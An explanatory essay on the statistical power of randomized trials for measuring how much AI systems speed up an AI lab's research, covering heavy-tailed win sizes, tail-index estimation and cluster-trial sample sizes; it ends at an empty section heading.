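# Can an AI lab detect a research speedup? Statistical power with few teams and rare large wins

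## The trial a lab would run and the three things that make it hard

AI labs now hand AI systems much of the work of finding ideas for better AI, testing them in experiments and building the ones that work into the next system. The labs want to know how much faster their research goes as a result. The *speedup* is the factor by which an AI system multiplies a team's rate of research progress, so a team with a speedup of 1.5 makes 50% more progress each month. To measure it, a lab could run a randomized trial in which it gives a new AI system to randomly chosen teams, withholds it from the rest, and compares what the two groups achieve.

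People outside the labs want this number too. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, has a safety policy with a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates the company's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI doing the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. On pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put Anthropic's improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But the measures that labs can collect most easily provide little evidence about whether AI caused the speedup.

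Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, rated the feasibility of fourteen possible measures. They rated staff surveys as highly feasible, since a company only has to ask. But a researcher who reports saving ten hours a week is giving an impression, which can be too high while the tools are new and too low once they are familiar. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

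Counts of code don't measure research progress, though they look more objective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code changed alongside experiments, researchers' time and a benchmark index. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) noticed that the charts show different trends. A naive reading of code per contributor would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Experiments per researcher doesn't measure research progress either, and a lab that picked one of these two measures after seeing the data could largely choose its result.

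That leaves trends in results, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or the computing power needed to reach a given score. These are closer to what people care about, but Chan and colleagues warn that better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all improve compute efficiency, so a gain in efficiency doesn't show which of them caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half after accounting for growth in the computing power available for experiments. A pseudonymous writer pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. On this reading, Anthropic's jump may just reflect the same advance in training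 models to reason, arriving later. More data on the same trend would not settle the argument, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its AI systems.

A trial supplies that missing comparison. One of Chan and colleagues' fourteen measures is a set of randomized trials that compare people working with AI, people working without it and AI working alone, all on AI research tasks. They rate the feasibility as moderate because skilled participants are expensive, someone has to design rules for how people and AI work together, and the groups have to work through matching sets of tasks in parallel. Adding an AI-only comparison costs very little where results for human experts already exist. But these trials would use set tasks, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge miss the ambiguous goals and long horizons of real research. A lab that wants to know about its own progress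 has to run the trial on its own research, while that research is going on.

### The example lab

Suppose a lab has 300 researchers in 30 teams of 10. For one year, 15 teams use a new AI system and 15 keep the previous one. The lab counts *wins*, which are research results that it adopts and whose size it can measure, for instance as the share of training compute a result saves. Without the new system, each team produces one large win a year on average.

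The trial compares the new system with the previous one rather than with no AI, partly because *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that more and more developers were refusing to join a study that might make them work without AI. A speedup of 1.5 in the example lab therefore means that research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new system as with the old one. It doesn't measure how much the old system was already contributing.

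The lab has to choose at random which teams get the system. If managers choose, they will tend to favor the keenest teams or the ones with the most promising projects, which would probably have done better anyway. With *random assignment*, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, apart from the new system, and the effects of luck can be calculated.

Say the year ends with 22 wins among the teams with the new system and 15 among the others, a ratio of about 1.47. It is tempting to announce a speedup of nearly 1.5. Statisticians begin instead from the *null hypothesis*, the supposition that the new system makes no difference. If the null hypothesis holds and the teams are all alike, each of the 37 wins is as likely to come from one group as from the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Toss a coin 37 times and it will split at least as unevenly as 22 to 15 about 32% of the time. That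 figure is the *p-value*: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and 0.32 is nowhere near it. (It does not follow that there is a 32% chance that the system is useless. The p-value takes uselessness as its starting point, so it cannot also be the probability of it.)

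A *confidence interval* is more informative. For 22 wins against 15, the 95% interval for the speedup runs from roughly 0.76 to 2.8. If a lab ran many trials and computed an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true speedup. This interval includes both a slowdown of about a quarter and a near tripling of research speed, so the lab has learned very little and can't conclude that the system has no effect.

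The lab could have predicted this by calculating the trial's *power*, the probability that the trial gives a statistically significant result when a speedup of a stated size is real. If the true speedup is 1.5, the example trial has a power of about 20%, while researchers usually aim for 80%. Even the 20% figure is generous, because it assumes that all teams are equally able, all wins count the same and all wins come from work done during the trial.

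The unit throughout is the team rather than the individual researcher, because members of a team share code, ideas and experiments. A researcher with the new system will help colleagues who lack it, and a win generally belongs to the whole team. Counting the 300 researchers separately would also overstate the evidence. Crediting each win to all ten members of the team would turn 22 wins against 15 into 220 against 150, and the p-value from the coin calculation would drop from 0.32 to about 0.0003. It would drop only because the calculation treats ten copies of each win as independent observations.

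### Few teams, rare large wins, long lags

A lab cannot recruit more teams the way a medical trial recruits more patients. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who run trials of AI assistance, in fields from biosecurity to education. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Their complaints concerned what to measure, what to compare it with and how far the results generalize, and hardly touched on statistical estimation. Estimation is harder to set aside with 30 teams, because random assignment balances the groups only on average over many possible draws, and a lab gets one draw. If 4 of the 30 teams are exceptional, all 4 end up in the same group in about 10% of draws, they split three to one in about half, and they split evenly in only 40%.

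Wins also differ in size, perhaps enormously. Research progress may have a *heavy tail*, which means that a few very large values make up much of the total. Suppose that 36 of the 37 wins have a size of 1 and the other has a size of 30. If the large win belongs to a team with the new system, the totals are 51 against 15 and the apparent speedup is 3.4. If it belongs to a team without the new system, the totals are 22 against 44, and the system seems to have cut progress in half. The lab's conclusion depends on one event, which may have had nothing to do with either AI system. Chan and colleagues make a related point about judging individual researchers, who can seem unproductive for a long time before a major breakthrough. A lab may therefore learn little from a year of data about how good a team is, let alone how good its tools are.

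Another difficulty is the *lag*, the time between the work that leads to a win and the date on which the lab counts the win. An idea that works in a small experiment has to survive larger ones, and then the lab has to adopt it. If the lag is six months, every win in the first half of a one-year trial comes from work that the teams did before the new system arrived, and a true speedup of 1.5 shows up as 1.25. A longer trial would dilute the effect less, but AI systems change during long trials. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about models that changed in the middle of a study and control groups that easily got access to AI tools. Both problems would be more severe in a lab, because withholding a better system from half its researchers for two years means slowing down its own work to measure the speedup.

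### What labs have published

No AI lab appears to have published a trial that randomized teams to measure research speedup, though labs may have run some privately. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners about 16 studies, three of which the practitioners did not expect to publish for proprietary or security reasons. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview, despite repeated approaches.

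The closest example from a lab is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a small trial involving robots. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed more of the tasks and took about half as long on them. The gap is large, but with only one team on each side, there is no way to separate the effect of Claude from the effect of having the better four people.

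METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomized individuals instead. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, a script for fine-tuning (giving an already trained model some further training). Some used Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 on that task. The individual is a suitable unit here because each participant works on the task separately. Fixing the task also avoids the problems of rare giant wins and lags, since everyone gets a score on the same scale at the end of the session. The method cannot capture the choice of what to work on, or whether a lab would adopt the result.

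*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a trial in which a large US firm introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in three waves from May 2022, randomly assigning teams to waves. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and, several months later, produced 17% more product prototypes. As described, the trial was close to ideal because it staggered the rollout, assigned whole teams, and measured outcomes at several stages from discovery toward a product.

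MIT disowned the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 16, 2025). After a confidential review, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It asked the preprint server hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, and the server later removed it, according to an editor's note from The Atlantic. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom the paper thanks for their guidance, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT has not said exactly what was wrong, citing student privacy law and its own policy.

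A staged rollout is still a respectable design, and Paskov and colleagues include it among the remedies they collected from practitioners. But a lab planning its own trial can't rely on the Toner-Rodgers figures for the size of the effect or for the large claimed differences between the best and worst scientists. It needs another source for its estimate of how uneven research output is.

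## Measuring how unevenly research progress arrives

A single giant win can decide a trial, as in the example lab, but only if wins are very uneven in size. If they are all about the same size, two randomly chosen groups of 15 teams will usually end the year with fairly similar totals. Before planning a trial, the lab should use its own record of past wins to find out which case it is closer to, or at least how much it can learn from that record.

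### Power laws and the tail index

The standard model of a heavy tail is the *power law*. If m is the size of the smallest win that the lab counts, the chance that a win is larger than x is (m/x)^α, where the exponent α is the *tail index*. Wins above ten times a given size are a tenth as common as wins above that size when the index is 1, and a thousandth as common when it is 3, so a lower index means a heavier tail. If the index is 2 or lower, the variance is infinite, which violates an assumption behind the usual statistical tests. If it is 1 or lower, the mean is also infinite, and the average size of past wins never converges because a win large enough to raise it substantially always arrives eventually.

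The index also fixes how much of the total the largest wins hold. Take the top fraction p of wins, so that p is 0.2 for the top fifth. These are the wins larger than m × p^(−1/α). In a power law with an index above 1, the average of all wins above a cutoff is always α/(α − 1) times the cutoff, wherever the cutoff lies. The average win in the top group is therefore p^(−1/α) times the average of all wins. Multiplying by the fraction p gives the group's share of the total:

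share = p^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail index | Share held by top fifth | Share held by top tenth | Share held by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 46% | 22% |
| 1.3 | 69% | 59% | 35% |

If all wins were the same size, the top fifth would account for 20% of the total gain. The shares in the table assume an unlimited number of wins. In a list of 30, the top fifth usually accounts for somewhat less than the table shows, because the list usually lacks the rare, very large wins that contribute so much to the theoretical total.

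The main alternative to the power law is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of a win's size follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply, such as how good an idea is, how widely it applies and how large the training runs that use it are. A lognormal can be very uneven, but its variance is always finite and very large wins are much rarer than under a power law. For example, if the natural logs of win sizes have a standard deviation of 1.06, the top fifth of wins account for 58% of the total, the same as under a power law with an index of 1.5. But the top 1% account for only 10%, against 22% under the power law. A win 100 times the size of the median turns up about once in 2,000 wins under the power law and about once in 150,000 under the lognormal. At 30 wins a year, the example lab would wait 67 years on average for such a win even under the power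 law, so waiting for one is not a practical way to tell which distribution applies.

### Evidence from AI research

The published evidence on AI mostly concerns algorithms for training language models. Researchers measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Gains multiply, so researchers usually divide credit among improvements on a log scale. If one improvement has a gain of 10 and another a gain of 2, the total gain is 20, and the first gets log 10 / log 20, or 77%, of the credit.

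In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, which they extrapolated to a total gain of about 22,000× over nine years. They estimated that the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design on which most later language models build, contributed a gain of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or about 20% of the total on a log scale (12% to 38%). Most of the progress must therefore have come from something else, but their method could not separate the other innovations, so it cannot show whether there were a few big ones or hundreds of small ones.

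In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that progress was much more concentrated. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and compared Transformers with the earlier LSTM (long short-term memory) networks. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one. Extrapolating these trends to 2023 compute budgets gave 352×. "Chinchilla rebalancing", a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data, contributed a further 3.7×. All the other changes in their total contributed only 2.6×. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total 3,360× gain, and the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88%.

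Most of the remaining innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than 2× each, and their gains overlapped. At small scale, all the innovations tested, including the switch to the Transformer, together gave a 7.9× gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. A lab that measures each win on its own and then multiplies them will overstate its progress in the same way.

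Ho and colleagues give the Transformer a fifth of the credit and the other paper gives it nearly three quarters, mostly because the two papers treat scale differently. In Ho and colleagues' fitted model, the Transformer's gain hardly depends on the size of the training run, rising only from 6.6× at 10^22 arithmetic operations to 7.2× at 10^25. If its advantage really grows with compute, then as developers build larger Transformers, their algorithms will seem to improve every year even if nobody changes them. The fitted model counts this growth as general progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they might be understating the Transformer's importance because it made scaling up more productive. Their larger total explains less of the difference, since a Transformer gain of 352× would still get 59% of the credit for a total gain of 22,000×.

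The 352× figure is shaky. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in its newsletter that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute. The newsletter cited a total gain of more than 20,000× from the paper for runs of 10^23 operations, while the revised paper gives 3,360× for runs about an eighth of that size. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling trends by 25% in either direction. But they didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks have contributed a great deal. A lab could record better data as one large win or as many small ones.

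A decade of work by a whole field should also contain larger wins than one lab sees in a year. If win sizes follow a power law with index α, the largest of n wins grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). With α = 1.5, the largest win is typically 4.6 times as large when there are ten times as many wins. The Transformer is evidence of how large a win can get, but a lab running a one-year trial will probably not see anything like it.

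The NanoGPT speedrun's timescale is closer to that of a trial. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight AI chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. The average record cut the time by about 4%. With help from an AI coding tool, METR graded each record by how non-obvious the idea was. Shallow ideas, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together made training about 21 times faster. Because speedups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, or 11% of the total speedup on a log scale.

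This need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues' result, because the depth of an idea is different from the size of its effect. One shallow record, which mostly involved adopting a newly released library called FlexAttention, made training 30% faster by itself. Estimating a tail index would require ranking the 77 records by the time they saved rather than by how clever they were.

The contest's rules also exclude the largest kinds of win. Contestants start from a Transformer and have to use the same hardware to reach the same target, so nobody can gain 352× by replacing the LSTM. The contest may also undervalue some ideas. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. The contest's times don't measure how much Muon helped those models. METR also found that most of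 the early records imported or adapted existing techniques. Ideas invented within the contest account for only 1.6× of the 31×.

Both histories include only successes. METR noted that the speedrun's record omits failed attempts, and Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations that the field had already adopted. Leaving out failures doesn't bias the tail index, which only describes the relative sizes of successes. If the power law holds, leaving out the smaller successes doesn't bias it either, since wins above a higher cutoff follow a power law with the same index. But progress is also uneven because some teams have no wins. A trial has to count those teams, and a history of successes can't show how many there are. If wins arrive independently at an average of one per team per year, about 37% of teams, or 11 of the 30 in the example lab, will have none in a given year.

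The lab also has to choose a scale for its wins, and the choice can make the same wins look fairly even or very uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading AI companies find gains of about 1.2× frequently, 2× sometimes and 10× every once in a while. These gains save 17%, 50% and 90% of training compute, so on that scale the largest is about 5 times the smallest. On a log scale, it is nearly 13 times the smallest. The same gains in effect give the lab 20%, 100% and 900% more compute, and on that scale the largest is 45 times the smallest.

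The share of compute saved can't exceed 100%, so it can't follow a power law, however much the largest wins matter to the lab. Chip-hours saved have no ceiling, but they also depend on how much the lab uses each improvement. When one improvement builds on another, the logs of their gains add up, except where the improvements overlap. Taking logs compresses large wins, but the record can still be uneven. For example, the 72% credited to the Transformer, based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, is on a log scale. Because an estimate of the tail index applies only to the scale used, the lab should estimate it on the scale it will later use to judge the trial.

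### Evidence from outside AI research

Internet companies have much longer records, because they test thousands of small product changes in randomized experiments. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), analyzed 1,466 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An average experiment had about 20 million users. The main outcome was the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for, and most changes barely moved it. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 0.063%, but the largest effect was 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations, which would practically never happen if the effects followed a bell curve.

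Azevedo and colleagues plotted the rank of each effect against its size on log scales and found a slope of 1.29 for the top 30 effects. They warned against reading too much into a line through so few points, and preferred a statistical model that separates true effects from measurement noise. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), they used a tail index of 1.31, close to their main estimate. They also cited evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. An index of 1.3 would mean that the top fifth of changes account for about 69% of the total.

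In the Bing study, Azevedo and colleagues threw out experiments with any sign of malfunction, because a few faulty experiments can look just like a few enormous successes. Their estimated tail indices also varied widely between outcome measures, from 0.84 to 4 in the 2018 draft. The measure with the thinnest tail was users' long-run engagement. Its effects had a standard deviation of 0.158% across experiments, the same as the average standard error of a single experiment. Nearly all the variation was therefore noise, and noise of this kind follows a bell curve. A lab that measures its wins imprecisely could likewise conclude that its tail is thin when it isn't.

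Not every company has reported heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted bell curves to the effects in three experiment programs at Netflix. This is weaker evidence of thin tails than it looks, because a fitted bell curve has a thin tail whatever the data are like. Still, Bing's index may not apply to a lab's own research, and Azevedo and colleagues cautioned against applying their results to very different settings.

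Returns from patents and new companies are even more uneven. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) presents eight data sets on the financial returns to innovation. Among 772 German patents, the most valuable tenth held 88% of the value, even though the sample included only patents that their owners had renewed for the full term. At six American universities, the top tenth of licensed patents brought in more than 90% of royalties each year. New drugs were the least uneven, with the top tenth holding 55% of the value for drugs introduced in the 1970s and 48% for those from the early 1980s.

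The estimated indices for the most valuable cases were 1.22 and 1.36 for the two sets of drugs and below 1 for everything else. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal usually fitted better than a power law, under which an index below 1 would mean an infinite average. On log scales, the points followed a curve that got steeper toward the largest values, so the estimated index depended on how much of the sample it covered. For the German patents, it was 0.42 across the whole sample and 0.87 for the top 81.

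The index also depended on when it was measured. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 technology companies after they went public and estimated the index for the 13 most valuable at each date. It fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. The companies' values had been fairly similar but became more unequal as successive gains and losses compounded. The values of research wins may also become more unequal over time if they depend on what other people build on them. A lab that measures every win on the day of adoption may therefore get a higher index than one that waits two years.

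Scherer and Harhoff concluded in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000) that even a large portfolio of projects doesn't average away the variation in returns, and a trial with 15 teams is a small portfolio. The patent figures probably overstate the problem, though, because a patent's value depends on market size and the luck of a product launch, neither of which affects how much training compute a new algorithm saves. The Bing data are closer to what a lab would measure, but changes to a mature search engine are probably more uniform than ideas in AI research.

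### Estimating the index from a lab's own wins

A lab that wants its own figure can start by listing every win it adopted over the past few years, with the date, team and size. It should measure all the wins on the same scale and compare each with the system the lab was using at the time. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs and nothing relative to standard Transformers. The lab should also retest its largest wins, since an error in one of them can outweigh all the other errors combined.

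The next step is to sort the wins from largest to smallest and plot each win's rank against its size, with both axes on log scales. If the sizes follow a power law, the points lie near a straight line with a slope of −α. If they follow a lognormal, the line bends and gets steeper toward the largest wins. Drawing the plot before calculating anything makes it easier to spot errors in the data and any bend, which a single number can hide. An ordinary regression line through the points gives a rough estimate of α, but its standard error will be much too small because ranking the points makes them depend on one another.

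The usual way to get a number is the *Hill estimate*. The lab chooses the k largest wins and uses the next largest as a cutoff. It divides each of the k wins by the cutoff, takes natural logs and adds them up. The estimate is k divided by that sum:

α ≈ k / [ln(x₁/c) + ln(x₂/c) + … + ln(x_k/c)]

where x₁ to x_k are the sizes of the k largest wins and c is the cutoff. Suppose a lab's six largest wins saved 20, 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4 million chip-hours. With the sixth as the cutoff, the five ratios are 5, 2.5, 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25. Their logs add up to 3.71, so the estimate is 5/3.71, or about 1.35. Had the largest win never happened, the other four would have given 1.90. If it had saved 40 million chip-hours instead of 20 million, the estimate would have been 1.13.

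Five wins are too few, and 20 are not much better. They would show that the lab's wins are uneven, which it presumably knows already, but not how uneven. A Hill estimate of the tail exponent α from the k largest wins has a standard error of about α/√k. If the 20 largest wins give an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 2.16. At the upper end, the variance is finite and the top fifth of wins account for 42% of the total, but at the lower end even the average is infinite.

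Twenty wins also can't reliably distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Suppose a lab had 100 wins from the lognormal described earlier, in which the top fifth of wins account for 58% of the total. A Hill estimate from the largest 20 would center on about 1.7, with a standard error of almost 0.4, so the lab could easily mistake its data for a power law with an index of 1.5. With enough data, the lab could tell the two apart by restricting the calculation to fewer, larger wins. The estimate would stay roughly the same for a power law but rise for the lognormal, reaching about 2.8 for the top 1%. With only 100 wins, though, the top 1% is a single win, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

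The choice of k adds a further difficulty. A small k makes the estimate depend on a few wins, while a large k includes ordinary wins that may not follow a power law. The lab can calculate the estimate for every k and look for a range where it stays steady, but with a few dozen wins the estimate will vary so much that several ranges may look steady. It is better to fix a rule in advance, such as using the top fifth of wins, and to report how much the estimate changes under other rules.

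To rule out an index of 2 when the estimate is 1.5, the lab would need about 35 wins in the tail. If the tail is the top fifth of all wins, that means recording 175 wins, which would take the example lab nearly six years. Estimating the index to within 0.1 would take more than 850 tail wins. A longer record helps only if the old wins resemble the new ones, but wins from six years ago came from smaller training runs, different methods, and teams with far weaker AI tools.

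The example lab therefore can't plan its trial around a single estimate of the index. It could reasonably repeat every calculation at 1.3, the value at Bing, at 3, and at its own estimate if that falls in between. If the trial works only at 3, its success depends on no team having a giant win that year.

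## Working out how many teams are needed

A lab should begin its calculations without giant wins, even if it expects them. The simplest calculation assumes that every win counts the same, none arrives late, and teams' results vary in an orderly way around an average. This gives a minimum number of teams, because each complication in a real lab raises the number needed. The lab wants to know the *smallest detectable speedup*, which a given trial would detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The trial may still detect a smaller speedup, but it will miss it more than one time in five.

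### Why 300 researchers are not 300 observations

Some outcomes are measured for each researcher, such as the number of experiments completed in a year. The example lab would have 300 measurements, but they wouldn't be independent, because teammates tend to have good and bad years together. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between teams rather than within them. When ρ is 0, teammates' results are no more alike than those of researchers from different teams, and when it is 1, everyone on a team has the same result.

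With m researchers in each team, this correlation multiplies the variance of the trial's result by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, Donner, Birkett and Buck described this formula, which applies to both counts and continuous measures. With teams of 10 and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 300 researchers therefore provide as much information as about 81 independent ones (300/3.7). If the lab analyzed them as 300 independent researchers, its standard errors would be too small by a factor of 1.9, and a useless system would produce a significant result about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

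The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and it is high by the standards of other fields. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials of teaching. The protocol for a workplace trial, *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, used 0.037, a figure from a study of Italian public servants, and treated 500 staff as equivalent to 375 independent ones. At 0.037, the example lab's 300 researchers would be equivalent to 225. But colleagues on a research team depend on one another's work much more than students in a class do. A win belongs to the whole team, so for wins ρ is effectively 1, the design effect is 10, and the lab has 30 independent observations.

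Hiring more researchers into the same teams hardly helps. As a team grows, the information it provides approaches that of 1/ρ independent researchers, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Thirty teams can therefore never be worth more than 100 independent researchers, and doubling every team to 20 people would only raise the total from 81 to 90. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check based on this limit. The lab works out how many people it would need in each group if it could randomize them individually, then multiplies that number by ρ. If it has fewer teams per group than the product, no team size will give the trial enough power. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between individuals takes 63 people per group, and 63 × 0.3 is 18.9. The example lab has 15 teams per group, so it couldn't detect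 that difference however large its teams were.

Adding teams helps much more than enlarging them. If the lab divided the same 300 people into 60 teams of 5, and ρ stayed at 0.3, they would provide as much information as 136 independent researchers. Unequal team sizes reduce that number. If teams average 10 people with a standard deviation of 5, the 300 provide only as much information as 67.

Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend randomizing the smallest practical units and question whether the risk of the treatment leaking between colleagues justifies randomizing whole clusters. Leakage shrinks the measured effect, but it often reduces power less than clustering does. Suppose the example lab randomized individual researchers, and those without the new system picked up 30% of its benefit from colleagues.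 The lab would need about twice as many people as it would without leakage, whereas randomizing teams would require 3.7 times as many. Randomizing teams would give more power only if leakage exceeded 48%.

So the lab has good reason to randomize individuals when the outcome is something like experiments completed. But it would underestimate the speedup unless it could measure the leak, which is hard when the leak consists of shared code and borrowed ideas. It also couldn't use wins as the outcome.

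### Comparing team averages

The lab can avoid estimating ρ by summarizing each team with a single number, such as its experiments per researcher, and comparing the 15 numbers in one group with the 15 in the other. If the teams are the same size, this loses no statistical power.

Let s be the standard deviation of these team numbers. The difference between two averages of 15 teams has a standard error of s × √(2/15), or 0.365s. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed about 2.05 standard errors. (The cutoff would be 1.96 in a large trial, but with 30 teams the lab has only a rough estimate of s. Hemming and Taljaard advise using a small-sample correction when a trial has fewer than about 40 clusters.) If the true difference were exactly at the cutoff, the trial would miss it half the time. For the measured difference to exceed the cutoff 80% of the time, the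 true difference has to be about 0.85 standard errors higher, or 2.9 in all. The trial can therefore detect a difference of 2.9 × 0.365s, or 1.06 standard deviations of the team outcome.

What this means as a speedup depends on how s compares with the average team's output.

| Standard deviation of the team outcome | Smallest detectable speedup with 15 teams per group | Teams per group needed to detect 1.5 |
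|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the mean | 1.27 | 6 |
| Half the mean | 1.53 | 17 |
| Equal to the mean | 2.06 | 64 |
| Twice the mean | 3.12 | 253 |

The trial works quite well if results vary as little between teams as in the top two rows. The number of experiments each team completes might vary that little, especially if the lab gives every team the same computing budget, but the number of wins varies more. If wins arrive independently at an average of one per team per year, the yearly number per team has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the mean, and the trial can't detect anything smaller than a doubling.

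Yearly totals vary more when the lab adds up the sizes of wins instead of counting them, which puts it further down the table. If sizes follow the lognormal described earlier, in which the top fifth of wins account for 58% of the total, a team's yearly total has a standard deviation of about 1.75 times its mean, and the smallest detectable speedup is about 2.9. Under a power law with a tail index of 3, it would be about 2.2. At an index of 2 or below, the standard deviation is infinite, so the calculation has no answer.

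### Counting wins

The table assumes that the new system raises a team's average without changing how much teams vary. This is too optimistic for counts, because counts with a higher average usually vary more. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean.

Suppose the *control group*, the teams that keep the previous system, can expect e wins over the whole trial, and the true speedup is R. The other group can then expect R × e wins. The expected difference is e(R − 1), and its variance is the sum of the two expected counts, e(1 + R). For 80% power, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 for the power. Setting e(R − 1) equal to 2.8 × √(e(1 + R)) and solving for e gives:

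e = 7.84 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

The example lab's control group produces 15 wins a year, so dividing e by 15 gives the length of the trial.

| True speedup | Wins needed in the control group | Years in the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 5.2 |
| 1.2 | 431 | 29 |

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare rates of disease. *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates* reproduces a table from a 1991 handbook on field trials against tropical diseases. The table gives the required number of events as 23.5 for a rate ratio of 2 and 431.2 for a ratio of 1.2. For 90% power, the requirements rise by about a third. Slowdowns are harder to detect than speedups of the same proportion, because the teams with the new system would have so few wins. To detect a halving of research speed, the lab would need 47 control wins, twice as many as for a doubling.

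In a one-year trial with 15 control wins, the smallest detectable speedup is about 2.3. Even if the system doubled the lab's research speed, the trial would miss the effect about four times in ten. Detecting a speedup of 1.2 is impractical because it would take 29 years, and the lab would replace the system being tested many times in that period.

Estimating the size of a speedup also takes more data than detecting one. The tropical disease handbook has a separate formula for the number of events needed to make a confidence interval as narrow as the researchers want. If the true speedup is 1.5 and the lab collects the 78 control wins needed to detect it, the 95% interval will typically run from about 1.1 to 2.0. The lab could say that the system helps, but not whether it adds a tenth to research speed or doubles it. To narrow the interval to between 1.25 and 1.8, the lab would need 193 control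 wins, which would take nearly 13 years.

All of these figures assume that the teams given the new system use it. Suppose only half of them do, and it makes those teams 1.5 times as fast. The group as a whole is then 1.25 times as fast, and the lab needs 282 control wins instead of 78.

The lab could count more wins by lowering its threshold. If each team then had five wins a year instead of one, the control group would have 75 in a single year, almost enough to detect a speedup of 1.5. This assumes that the system speeds up small wins as much as large ones and that all teams are equally productive.

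### Teams that differ

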